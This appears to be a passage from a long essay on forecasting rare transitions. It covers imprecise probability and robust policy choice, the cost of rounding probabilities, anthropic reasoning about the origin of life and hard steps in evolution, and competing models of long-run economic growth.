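Someone who won't give a single probability may be willing to give a range. In the theory of imprecise probability, a forecaster who says "between 5 and 40 percent" holds the whole set of probabilities in that range and doesn't favour any of them, including the midpoint of about 22 percent.

Evidence updates each probability in the set separately. In the earlier example of the industrial revolution, a forecaster who starts with a range of 10 to 50 percent for the hypothesis that take-offs are easy ends with 31 to 80 percent, which is higher but no narrower. A forecaster who claims complete ignorance and starts with 0 to 100 percent ends with the same range, so we have to rule something out beforehand to learn anything from a precedent.

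Decisions can be easier than forecasts, because a plan may be good across a whole range of probabilities. Suppose a government thinks the chance of an economic transition is between 5 and 40 percent, and that the transition would do $100 billion of damage if nobody prepared. A modest plan costs $2 billion and would reduce the damage to $40 billion. It saves $60 billion if the transition comes, so it is worth its cost whenever the probability is above 2/60, or 3.3 percent. The plan is therefore better than doing nothing at every probability in the range, and the government can adopt it without settling on a single probability.

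Now add an ambitious plan that costs $12 billion and would reduce the damage to $10 billion. The table gives the expected total of cost and damage, in billions of dollars:

| | 5% chance | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Modest plan | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Ambitious plan | 12.5 | 14 | 16 |

The modest plan is best if the probability is below one third, and the ambitious plan is best if it is above. Since the range includes probabilities on both sides of one third, neither plan is best throughout.

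Robust decision-making means seeking a plan that does tolerably well in all the cases we take seriously, even if it isn't the best in any of them. One way to do this is to compare how far each plan could fall behind the best alternative. The modest plan is at worst $2 billion behind, if the probability is 40 percent, while the ambitious plan is at worst $8.5 billion behind, if the probability is 5 percent. By this test the government should choose the modest plan.

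But the answer depends on the range. If its upper end rises above about 62 percent, the same test favours the ambitious plan. The test also favours that plan if the government refuses to give a range and considers every probability from 0 to 100 percent. Declining to give a number therefore still affects which plan the test favours, and it doesn't necessarily favour caution about spending.

Kay and King recommend strategies of this general type. *Beyond positivism*, a King's College London review of their book, describes these strategies as robust and flexible enough to cope with events that nobody predicted. Spare hospital beds, for example, would help in an epidemic of a virus that doesn't exist yet. The table also leaves out the value of flexibility. A government that starts with the modest plan may be able to expand it if the signs get worse.

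Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The modest plan fails this test unless it brings at least $2 billion of other benefits, perhaps by retraining workers who would have needed it anyway. A commenter asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. I think this objection is fair, because if we consider only plans that pay for themselves at zero risk, we let the lowest estimates rule out plans that would be worthwhile at higher ones.

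### Choices imply odds

Bayesians reply that we can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that rejects the modest plan is acting as if the chance of a transition were below 3.3 percent, and one that chooses the ambitious plan is acting as if it were above a third. In *Radical uncertainty*, Kay quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1976 that he had ignored the distinction between risk and uncertainty because he did not think it valid.

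Knight and Keynes accepted part of this. Knight said that a man betting on an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal. Keynes said that the need to act compels us to behave as if we had calculated the probabilities. They denied only that such behaviour shows we know anything about the chances.

A choice also reveals less than the reply suggests. By adopting the modest plan over the other two, the government shows only that it is acting as if the probability were between 3.3 and 33 percent. And some people's choices don't fit any probability. In a puzzle devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if there were fewer than 30 black balls, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow",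 as if there were more than 30. Bayesians generally consider this a mistake, while defenders of imprecise probability consider it a reasonable preference for bets with known odds.

Stating the number has practical advantages too. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities let us hold forecasters to account and can complement scenario planning. Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

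### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether precise numbers contain information that vaguer expressions lose. It used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date and whether China's economic growth would exceed a given rate.

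The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, a forecast of 95 percent becomes 83 percent. They then compared the forecasts' Brier scores before and after this rounding. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

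Here is how much worse the scores became, on average across the questions, with medians in brackets:

| Rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins, like "we judge that it will" | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| Three bins, like low, moderate and high confidence | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| The seven official phrases of US intelligence | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6% (1.7%) |

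The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. If an event happens, rounding a 95 percent forecast down to 83 percent raises the score from 0.0025 to 0.028, an elevenfold increase but a small absolute one. For forecasters as a whole, sorting forecasts into seven categories kept nearly all the information. The study is therefore strong evidence against saying only "likely" or "unlikely", but much weaker evidence for distinguishing 62 percent from 65.

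It also provides little evidence about rare events. When the researchers rounded only the forecasts below about 14 percent, the median score for forecasters as a whole improved by 0.5 percent, although the average got worse. Superforecasters still lost accuracy by both measures. In the 2022 tournament on AI extinction, all the quartiles for both groups fell within this range. Most people's distinctions within it may not improve accuracy, even on questions much easier than extinction.

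The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that they can't draw conclusions from their data about forecasts over several years. The questions also concerned familiar kinds of event, such as elections, for which a forecaster could often find a reference class. We can't assume that the same people would do as well on a transition that has happened once and might not happen again for decades.

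The study does give us a reason to distrust confident claims that a subject is too complex for probabilities. Many foreign policy analysts had said this about world politics, yet the forecasters' average Brier score was 0.153, better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by always answering 50 percent. Keynes put the prospect of a European war among the things about which we simply do not know. Forecasters evidently do know something about questions of that kind over a few months, but his other examples concerned the world twenty or more years ahead, which the tournament did not test.

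## The evolution of intelligence: what we can learn from an event we had to observe

If intelligence had never evolved on Earth, nobody would be here to notice. Any species that asks how probable its own evolution was will therefore find that it did evolve, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. By contrast, geologists could have noticed that their sediments showed no sign of the carbon release of 56 million years ago if it had never happened.

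We could only have observed a history in which intelligence evolved, so for a Bayesian, the fact that it did seems to have a likelihood ratio of 1 and to provide no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. But we also know when it evolved, roughly how much longer the Earth will stay habitable, and what became of other animals, and these facts could have been different. People disagree about how much evidence such facts provide, and some argue that our existence is itself more informative than it looks.

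The mathematics is clearest for an earlier event that we also had to find in our past, the origin of life.

### Life's early start

Life left traces on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested this inference with a simple model in which life has the same chance of beginning in every year that a planet is habitable. If life begins at an average rate of λ times per billion years, the probability that it has begun within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt).

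Let a be the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the earliest evidence of life. Let b be the longest that life could have taken to begin and still leave time for observers to evolve by now. We could not have found ourselves on a planet where life took longer than b, so we should compare the Earth only with planets where it took less. Among those, the share on which life began within a is:

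(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is very small, 1 − e^(−λa) is almost exactly λa and 1 − e^(−λb) is almost exactly λb, so λ cancels and leaves a/b. In other words, if life was extremely unlikely to begin but did so anyway, it was equally likely to begin at any point in the time allowed. The likelihood ratio between "life begins easily" and "life is very rare" is therefore b/a. Spiegel and Turner worked it out for several sets of dates, in billions of years:

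| Assumptions | a | b | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late evidence of life; observers need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Early evidence of life; observers need at least 1 billion years | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Life began almost at once; observers need at least 1 billion years | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |

Nobody has evidence for the dates in the last row. With the more realistic dates, life's early start favours, by at most 15 to 1, the hypothesis that life starts easily. Because λ cancels, the ratio is the same whether the rival hypothesis is that life begins on one planet in a thousand or only once in the observable universe.

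A factor of 15 leaves a lot of room for the prior. Here is what happens to three forecasters who use the dates in the middle row but start with different ideas of ignorance:

| What the forecaster treats as equally probable at first | Chance that life takes over a billion years on average, before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1,000 per billion years | 0.1% | 0.01% |
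| Every order of magnitude of the rate, from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years | 50% | About 10% |
| Every average wait from a million to a trillion years | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Someone who spreads belief evenly over rates is almost certain that life begins quickly, and someone who spreads it evenly over waiting times is almost certain that it doesn't, both before and after considering the evidence. Spiegel and Turner prefer the middle prior, since we don't know even the order of magnitude of the rate. But the result then depends on the lower limit of the range. Extending the range down to one origin of life in the observable universe raises the 10 percent to about 38 percent.

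An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis made this mistake. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that life has at least a 13 percent chance of arising on a planet like ours, but most of that confidence came from an unstated prior much like the one in the top row. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, found the evidence much weaker, and compatible with life having begun only once in the history of the universe.

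Microbes on Mars with a separate origin would be far better evidence, because we could have existed without them. Suppose life had half a billion years to begin there. The probability that it did is 1 − e^(−λ/2). Since our existence doesn't require us to condition on Martian life, this probability falls towards zero as λ does. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years, it is 0.0005, so finding Martian life would raise the likelihood ratio against a rate that low from 15 to about 30,000.

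### Earlier dates and stronger odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume a minimum time for observers to evolve. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) instead treats intelligence as a second random event with its own unknown rate. Intelligence can arise only after life has begun, and both must arise within the T billion years that the Earth is habitable.

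Suppose that intelligence is rare. If life is rare too, then on the few planets where both arise in time, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is equally probable. Plotted against each other, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. We know only that life took less than a, which also leaves an uncertainty of a in how long intelligence took, so our own history lies somewhere in a square of area a². Its probability is a² divided by T²/2, or 2a²/T². If life begins almost immediately, only the wait for intelligence varies, and the probability is a/T. Dividing a/T by 2a²/T² gives the likelihood ratio in favour of rapid life:

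T / (2a)

The formula is slightly different when a is large. Kipping showed that the ratio only rises if intelligence is less rare, so this value is a minimum. He took T to be 5.3 billion years, of which 0.9 billion are still to come.

The ratio grows as geologists find earlier evidence of life. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) updated the ratio using a new estimate for the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends. Biologists had dated this ancestor by comparing genes that were duplicated before it lived.

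| Evidence of life | Age, billions of years | Minimum odds for rapid life |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.5 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites (layered microbial structures) in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in an ancient zircon crystal, which some geologists dispute | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The latest figure exceeds 10 to 1, the conventional threshold for strong evidence, for any future lifespan of the biosphere. Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up, and that conditions like the Earth's may be rare. His 2020 analysis only slightly favored, by 3 to 2, the view that intelligence would seldom evolve again if we reran the Earth's history.

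Spiegel and Turner regarded 15 to 1 as borderline, while Kipping calls 13 to 1 strong, so they disagree more about how much evidence should convince us than about the evidence itself. At 13 to 1, someone who initially gave life a 50 percent chance of emerging rapidly would now give it 93 percent, while someone who started at 0.1 percent would only reach 1.3 percent.

### Whether our existence is itself evidence

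These analyses all assume that we learn nothing from the mere fact that life arose here. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disagrees. He thinks this assumption confuses evidence we already have with evidence that had to come out as it did. If a coin lands heads three times, the result is now certain, but we still judge the coin by how probable three heads were before anyone tossed it. He wants us to judge the origin of life in the same way, by how probable it was on the lifeless Earth.

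The coin example doesn't settle the matter, because anyone could have observed tails. Whitmire's better example is your own conception. Suppose your parents had an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If you considered it equally probable beforehand that they were or weren't using contraception, your existence should make you 99 percent sure that they weren't. This inference seems sound, even though you couldn't have observed that you were never conceived.

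To apply this to life, Whitmire argues that processes governed by different physics rarely take similar lengths of time. Of some 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of the Earth's year. The chemistry that produces life has little to do with the nuclear physics that determines how long the Sun shines, so life probably takes either much less time than a planet has or much more. Life on Earth was almost certain in advance in the first case, but had less than a one in ten chance in the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 10, which raises the probability of the first case from 50 percent to above 91 percent.

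I worry that this argument proves too much. The same reasoning would make our existence trillion-to-one evidence against the hypothesis that life has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising on each planet, even if the universe had so many planets that observers were bound to exist somewhere.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that blocks this step. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask for the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists and is the observer "selected" from everyone in the universe. "Selected" only means that Alice could not have known in advance which observer she would be. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the probability that she exists is about εM, and the probability that she is the one selected is 1/M. The product is ε, so the number of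 observers cancels, provided there is at least one.

Once we account for selection, our existence is evidence only against hypotheses under which the universe would probably contain no observers. In a universe with a million suitable planets, it is evidence against the chance of observers arising on each planet being much below one in a million, but not against a chance of one in a hundred thousand. Without the selection step, Alice could start with no idea of even the order of magnitude of how common life is and conclude, from inside a prison cell, that there is a 99.9 percent chance that life arises on more than one planet in a thousand.

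Brewer and colleagues then take into account how early life started, assuming that it took half a billion years and could have taken ten billion. This timing is about seven times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under a very low one, and its probability is almost the same for all very low rates. They conclude that the early start doesn't rule out pessimistic possibilities. They also show that the formulas Brewer used in 2008 and Kipping in 2020 are compatible, because they treat different facts as already known. A likelihood ratio of 7 or 13 is real evidence, but it isn't enough to dismiss hypotheses that we had good reason to take seriously beforehand.

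### Hard steps

Life began early in the Earth's habitable period, but intelligence arrived late, which has led some people to conclude that intelligence is rare. Carter first made the best-known argument for this in 1983 and restates it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Like Whitmire, he assumes that the timescale on which intelligence evolves is unrelated to the timescale on which the Sun ages. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than the Sun ages, we should expect to live on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long, that would be an odd coincidence. But if it typically takes far longer, the few planets that produce observers must do so before they become uninhabitable, often not long before.

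Carter, a physicist, attributes the long wait for intelligence to hard steps, which are evolutionary changes whose expected wait exceeds the time available. He compares them with throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. The origin of complex cells might be one.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with a set of locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who pick all five in time. Their times for the two easy locks reflect how easy those locks are, but the other three locks each take them about the same time, between a fifth and a third of an hour. This would hold even if one of the locks took a million years on average. So when we look back at our own past, we can't infer how difficult a hard step was from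 how long it took.

It can tell us something about how many hard steps there were. If every step is hard, the successful histories scatter the steps at random over the available time, like n points dropped on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so step number r comes on average at:

r × T / (n + 1)

The last gap is the time left after observers appear. In 1983 Carter thought that the Earth had been habitable for about 5 billion years and would remain so for another 5 billion, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the remaining time to about 1 billion years, and he now thinks there were between four and eight hard steps, most likely five, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans. The date of the origin of life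 is too uncertain to use, but the gaps between the other candidates range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years and average about 0.8, close to the 0.86 that the formula gives for six steps in 6 billion years.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because random points are seldom evenly spaced. The chance that n hard steps leave at least a share g of the time unused is (1 − g)^n. For a planet that is habitable for 5.5 billion years, this gives:

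| Hard steps | Average time left, billions of years | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |

The timing is therefore good evidence against dozens of hard steps but hardly helps us tell three from seven. It also makes it unlikely that several hard steps came close together. If there were five and the last was the emergence of humans, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the other four happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

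### A planet that was not ready

Carter's argument assumes that an easy step would have no reason to come late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. For most of its history, the Earth had too little oxygen for humans. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level. Open fires, which industry as we know it requires, need about 88 percent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of the planet's history had passed.

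If humans could have appeared only from then on, we came much less late in the available time. With another billion years to go, we appeared 29 percent of the way through it. A single hard step would happen that early 29 percent of the time, and an easy step could too, so we can no longer infer much from the timing about whether there was a hard step.

Mills and colleagues also question the usual evidence that particular steps were hard, which is that each happened only once. They describe several ways in which a probable event could look unique:

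- **Lost evidence.** The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organs by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known species, so if it had died out, they might never have known.
- **Competition.** The first organisms to make an innovation may occupy its niche and prevent others from repeating it. Humans may have done this to the Neanderthals.
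- **A changed environment.** Life filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life could begin again.

Carter had anticipated part of this, as he thinks the rise of oxygen was a product of evolution and so may have followed from one of the hard steps. Mills and colleagues accept that their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was probable. They argue that oxygen may have been bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved, but estimates of how long that would take range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

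Mills and colleagues take a mechanistic approach and look for the cause of the delay, whereas Carter's calculation needs only a few dates and treats everything in between as luck. Astronomers may be able to test their explanation by looking at the atmospheres of other planets. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare even on planets with life. Like life on Mars, those atmospheres would be free of the selection effect, because our existence didn't depend on them.

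### Crows and octopuses as extra trials

We can also look for such evidence on our own planet. Any innovation that humans needed must appear in our ancestry, however improbable it was, but it didn't have to appear in other lineages. Biologists call the independent appearance of similar traits convergent evolution.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to navigate by sound, to show what we can learn from a trait that observers could exist without. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets with observers or on all of them. Because we could have existed without it, finding it on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1.

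Intelligent animals provide similar evidence about some of the steps towards human intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. It therefore seems unlikely that evolving tool use from a primitive nervous system took extraordinary luck.

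But these animals are only partly independent trials. All of them inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. They may also have inherited less obvious precursors to intelligence. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had. Crows, elephants and humans also all evolved after an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs. If all these animals depended on the same lucky inheritance or asteroid impact, they are closer to one trial than to four.

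None of them has reached a human level either. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible readings: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last stretch from crows and chimpanzees to humans is a hard step, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain design unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second technological species does little to help us choose among these, since the first one may prevent others from evolving, as Mills and colleagues also suggest.

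The first design for a nervous system may have a similar effect. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop much further. If the first form also keeps out all others, few planets will produce intelligence, but on those that do, the steps would show no sign of delay. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the hard-steps model can't detect dead ends like this.

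### From evolution to engineers

Several people have forecast artificial intelligence from the evolution of intelligence, arguing that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. But the comparison doesn't account for the selection effect. We could only have lived on a planet where intelligence evolved, whereas our existence didn't depend on flight, which evolved several times but never among our ancestors.

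Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the argument survives this objection. They compare two hypotheses, one that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and the other that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Which hypothesis our existence supports depends on how observers should reason, which is disputed, and they explain the two main positions with a coin toss.

God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room is among the first ten.

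According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that actually exists. Before you learn your room number, you have no reason to favour either result, since you would find yourself in a room either way. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, you should be 99 percent sure of heads, because this was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1 percent chance if it landed tails.

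Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Before learning your room number, you should think tails 100 times as probable as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people. Learning the number then brings the odds back to even.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. Even biological evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would barely change this conclusion. But this reasoning does not favour intelligence evolving quickly everywhere, because few observers would then find themselves on a planet as old as ours with no sign of anyone else.

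Many philosophers think that nobody should reach such strong conclusions about biology from so little biological evidence. The self-indication assumption also has the odd result that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Whitmire's treatment of our existence works in much the same way as this assumption, which he mentions as a controversial argument for his view. Brewer and colleagues include the selection step to avoid this kind of conclusion, and their method is closely related to the self-sampling assumption.

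Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence favours neither hypothesis, so we have to rely on evidence from timing and from other animals. Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The support is strongest for the period since the first nervous systems, for which the octopus and the crow provide evidence and the hard-steps model predicts few hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom consider this period the most important for AI because engineers don't have to reinvent the cell.

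Even so, the forecast also assumes that engineers can soon solve a problem if evolution could solve it without extraordinary luck. If they try to do this by running evolution on computers, the forecast also depends on how much computing power that would take. If they use another method, confidence in them has to come from their own record. A forecaster with enough confidence in them wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since people can sometimes solve problems that evolution couldn't.

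### Precedents that we did not have to observe

Selection effects can also hide dangers. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considers a huge volcanic eruption that had a 50 percent chance of occurring in some past period and that humans had a 10 percent chance of surviving. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that people survive. People are therefore alive to study the past in 55 histories, and only 5 of those, or 9 percent, contain an eruption. If they estimate the risk from their own past, they will on average get less than a fifth of the true figure. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, the record contains no information about its risk.

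The industrial revolution is largely free of this problem, because if it hadn't happened, there would still be people to notice its absence. We can therefore use Spiegel and Turner's model without dividing by the probability that observers exist. If take-offs happen once in a million years on average, the chance of at least one in the 10,000 years since farming began is about 1 percent. If they happen once in 2,000 years, it is over 99 percent. The single precedent therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 100 to 1. Under the self-sampling assumption, the occurrence of an event that we had to observe would favour neither.

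Cumulative culture is more like intelligence in this respect. A species needs language and a store of inherited knowledge to ask how probable cumulative culture was, so every species that asks will have it. Traditions in other animals are therefore better evidence of how easily culture arises than the fact that it arose in humans.

A weaker selection effect still applies to the industrial revolution. Rich societies can afford far more economists than poor ones, so most people who study growth will live after a take-off even if take-offs are rare. Forecasters also choose this precedent because it was so dramatic. If they had searched history for the largest change, its size would partly reflect the search, and they should expect the next transition to be less extreme. To correct for this, they would have to look at smaller accelerations too.

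## The industrial revolution: a single break or one of a series

The number of precedents we can forecast from depends on how we describe economic history, even if we all use the same figures. Some people see one break between thousands of years of slow growth and two centuries of fast growth. Others see the industrial revolution as the latest of several jumps, with the start of farming as an earlier one. Still others see growth that has been speeding up since the first farmers, without any jumps.

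### Growth modes

A growth mode is a period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted a few such modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In the simplest version, he adds them together:

output = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here t is the date, each d is the doubling time of one mode, and each a sets that mode's starting size. A fast mode can start too small to detect and still eventually overtake the others.

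Hanson prefers a version with an extra parameter for each transition, which allows it to be abrupt or gradual. This version needs only three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

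(The first comparison is with the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.)

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when this might start, Hanson assumed that industry would multiply world output by as much as an earlier mode had. Using hunting and farming as the earlier mode gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and using brain growth gave 2072. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

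The speed looks much better determined than the date, but only if industry is treated as one mode. When Hanson simply added the modes together, he needed four. The extra mode, which he found hard to interpret, had a doubling time of 58 years and became dominant around 1730. Industry then had a doubling time of 15 years and became dominant in 1903. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it splits the industrial revolution into accelerations of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Splitting one case into two makes the spread between cases look much larger, and the same method then gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

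Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The simpler, four-mode model came close, predicting 35-fold growth, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the check doesn't show that either model could predict a new mode before it started.

### Hyperbolic growth

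In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the total rises. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. For most of history, extra output allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer, so the population grew and had still more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer set out the best-known version of this explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates that went back a million years.

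*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation they add four units of each input. That triples every input, from two to six, so output grows ninefold, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

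Technology makes the difference because people can share an idea without using it up. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled in each of the first two generations.

The simplest equation for such growth is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is population or output, and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever Y doubles. For any B above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Y therefore becomes infinite at some date T:

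Y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to world population, which they jokingly predicted would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect everything that followed. He fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE and estimated that B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. In his simulations of the future, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He doesn't believe this will happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output in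 his model collapsed instead of exploding.

On this description, the industrial revolution is part of a longer trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plotted the economy's doubling time against its size and found the industrial revolution almost perfectly on trend, though the group called its analysis very crude. Forecasters can then use the whole record of how growth varied with size as evidence. Roodman's preferred estimate uses 35 observations, 21 of them from before 1600.

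### A one-off transition

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thinks the industrial revolution may have been a "phase transition". Something had been holding growth back, and then a barrier fell, or a new feedback began, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast growth. In its simplest form, this description needs only two growth rates and a date:

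growth rate = g₁ before the transition, g₂ after it

Garfinkel suspects that growth before the transition was messy and had a rough upper limit, which differed between foragers and farmers. Farmers, for example, could accumulate draught animals and cleared land, while people who moved around could not. But farmers still got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much each person could produce.

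A closer look reveals still more cases. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's post, pointed out that every improvement has a limited effect. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a lot and later ones gain less, until every farm that wants a tractor has one. Seemingly smooth exponential growth is made up of many of these limited gains, and it speeds up when they come closer together. An improvement also noticeably raises total output only if it affects a large part of the economy. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have had little effect on the total, because most people worked in farming.

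### Three continuations of one past

A hypothetical economy shows how the descriptions lead to different forecasts. Suppose its output 1,800 years ago was 1 and growing by 0.1 percent a year. Today its output is 100 and growing by 1 percent a year. We have no records from the years between.

The growth rate rose tenfold while output rose 100-fold, so the fitted hyperbola has B = 0.5, because 100^0.5 is 10. On this curve, output becomes infinite after 1/(B × current growth rate) years, which is 1/(0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years.

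A single break fits equally well. If growth was 0.1 percent for the first 1,488 years and 1 percent for the last 312, output also rises from 1 to 100. A forecaster who thinks such a transition happens only once expects growth to stay at 1 percent. One who believes in a series of growth modes expects the rate to jump tenfold again. If the slow mode multiplied output by 100 over its whole duration and the current mode does the same, the next jump comes in about 149 years.

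| Years from now | One-off transition | Growth modes | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 272 | 272 | 400 |
| 180 | 605 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 739 | 74,000 | Infinite |

The first two forecasters disagree completely about the future even though they agree about every year of the past. The third disagrees with both about the past but expects much the same future as the one who believes in growth modes. Historical research could help show whether growth sped up smoothly or suddenly, but even with perfect records we could not know whether a sudden change will happen again.

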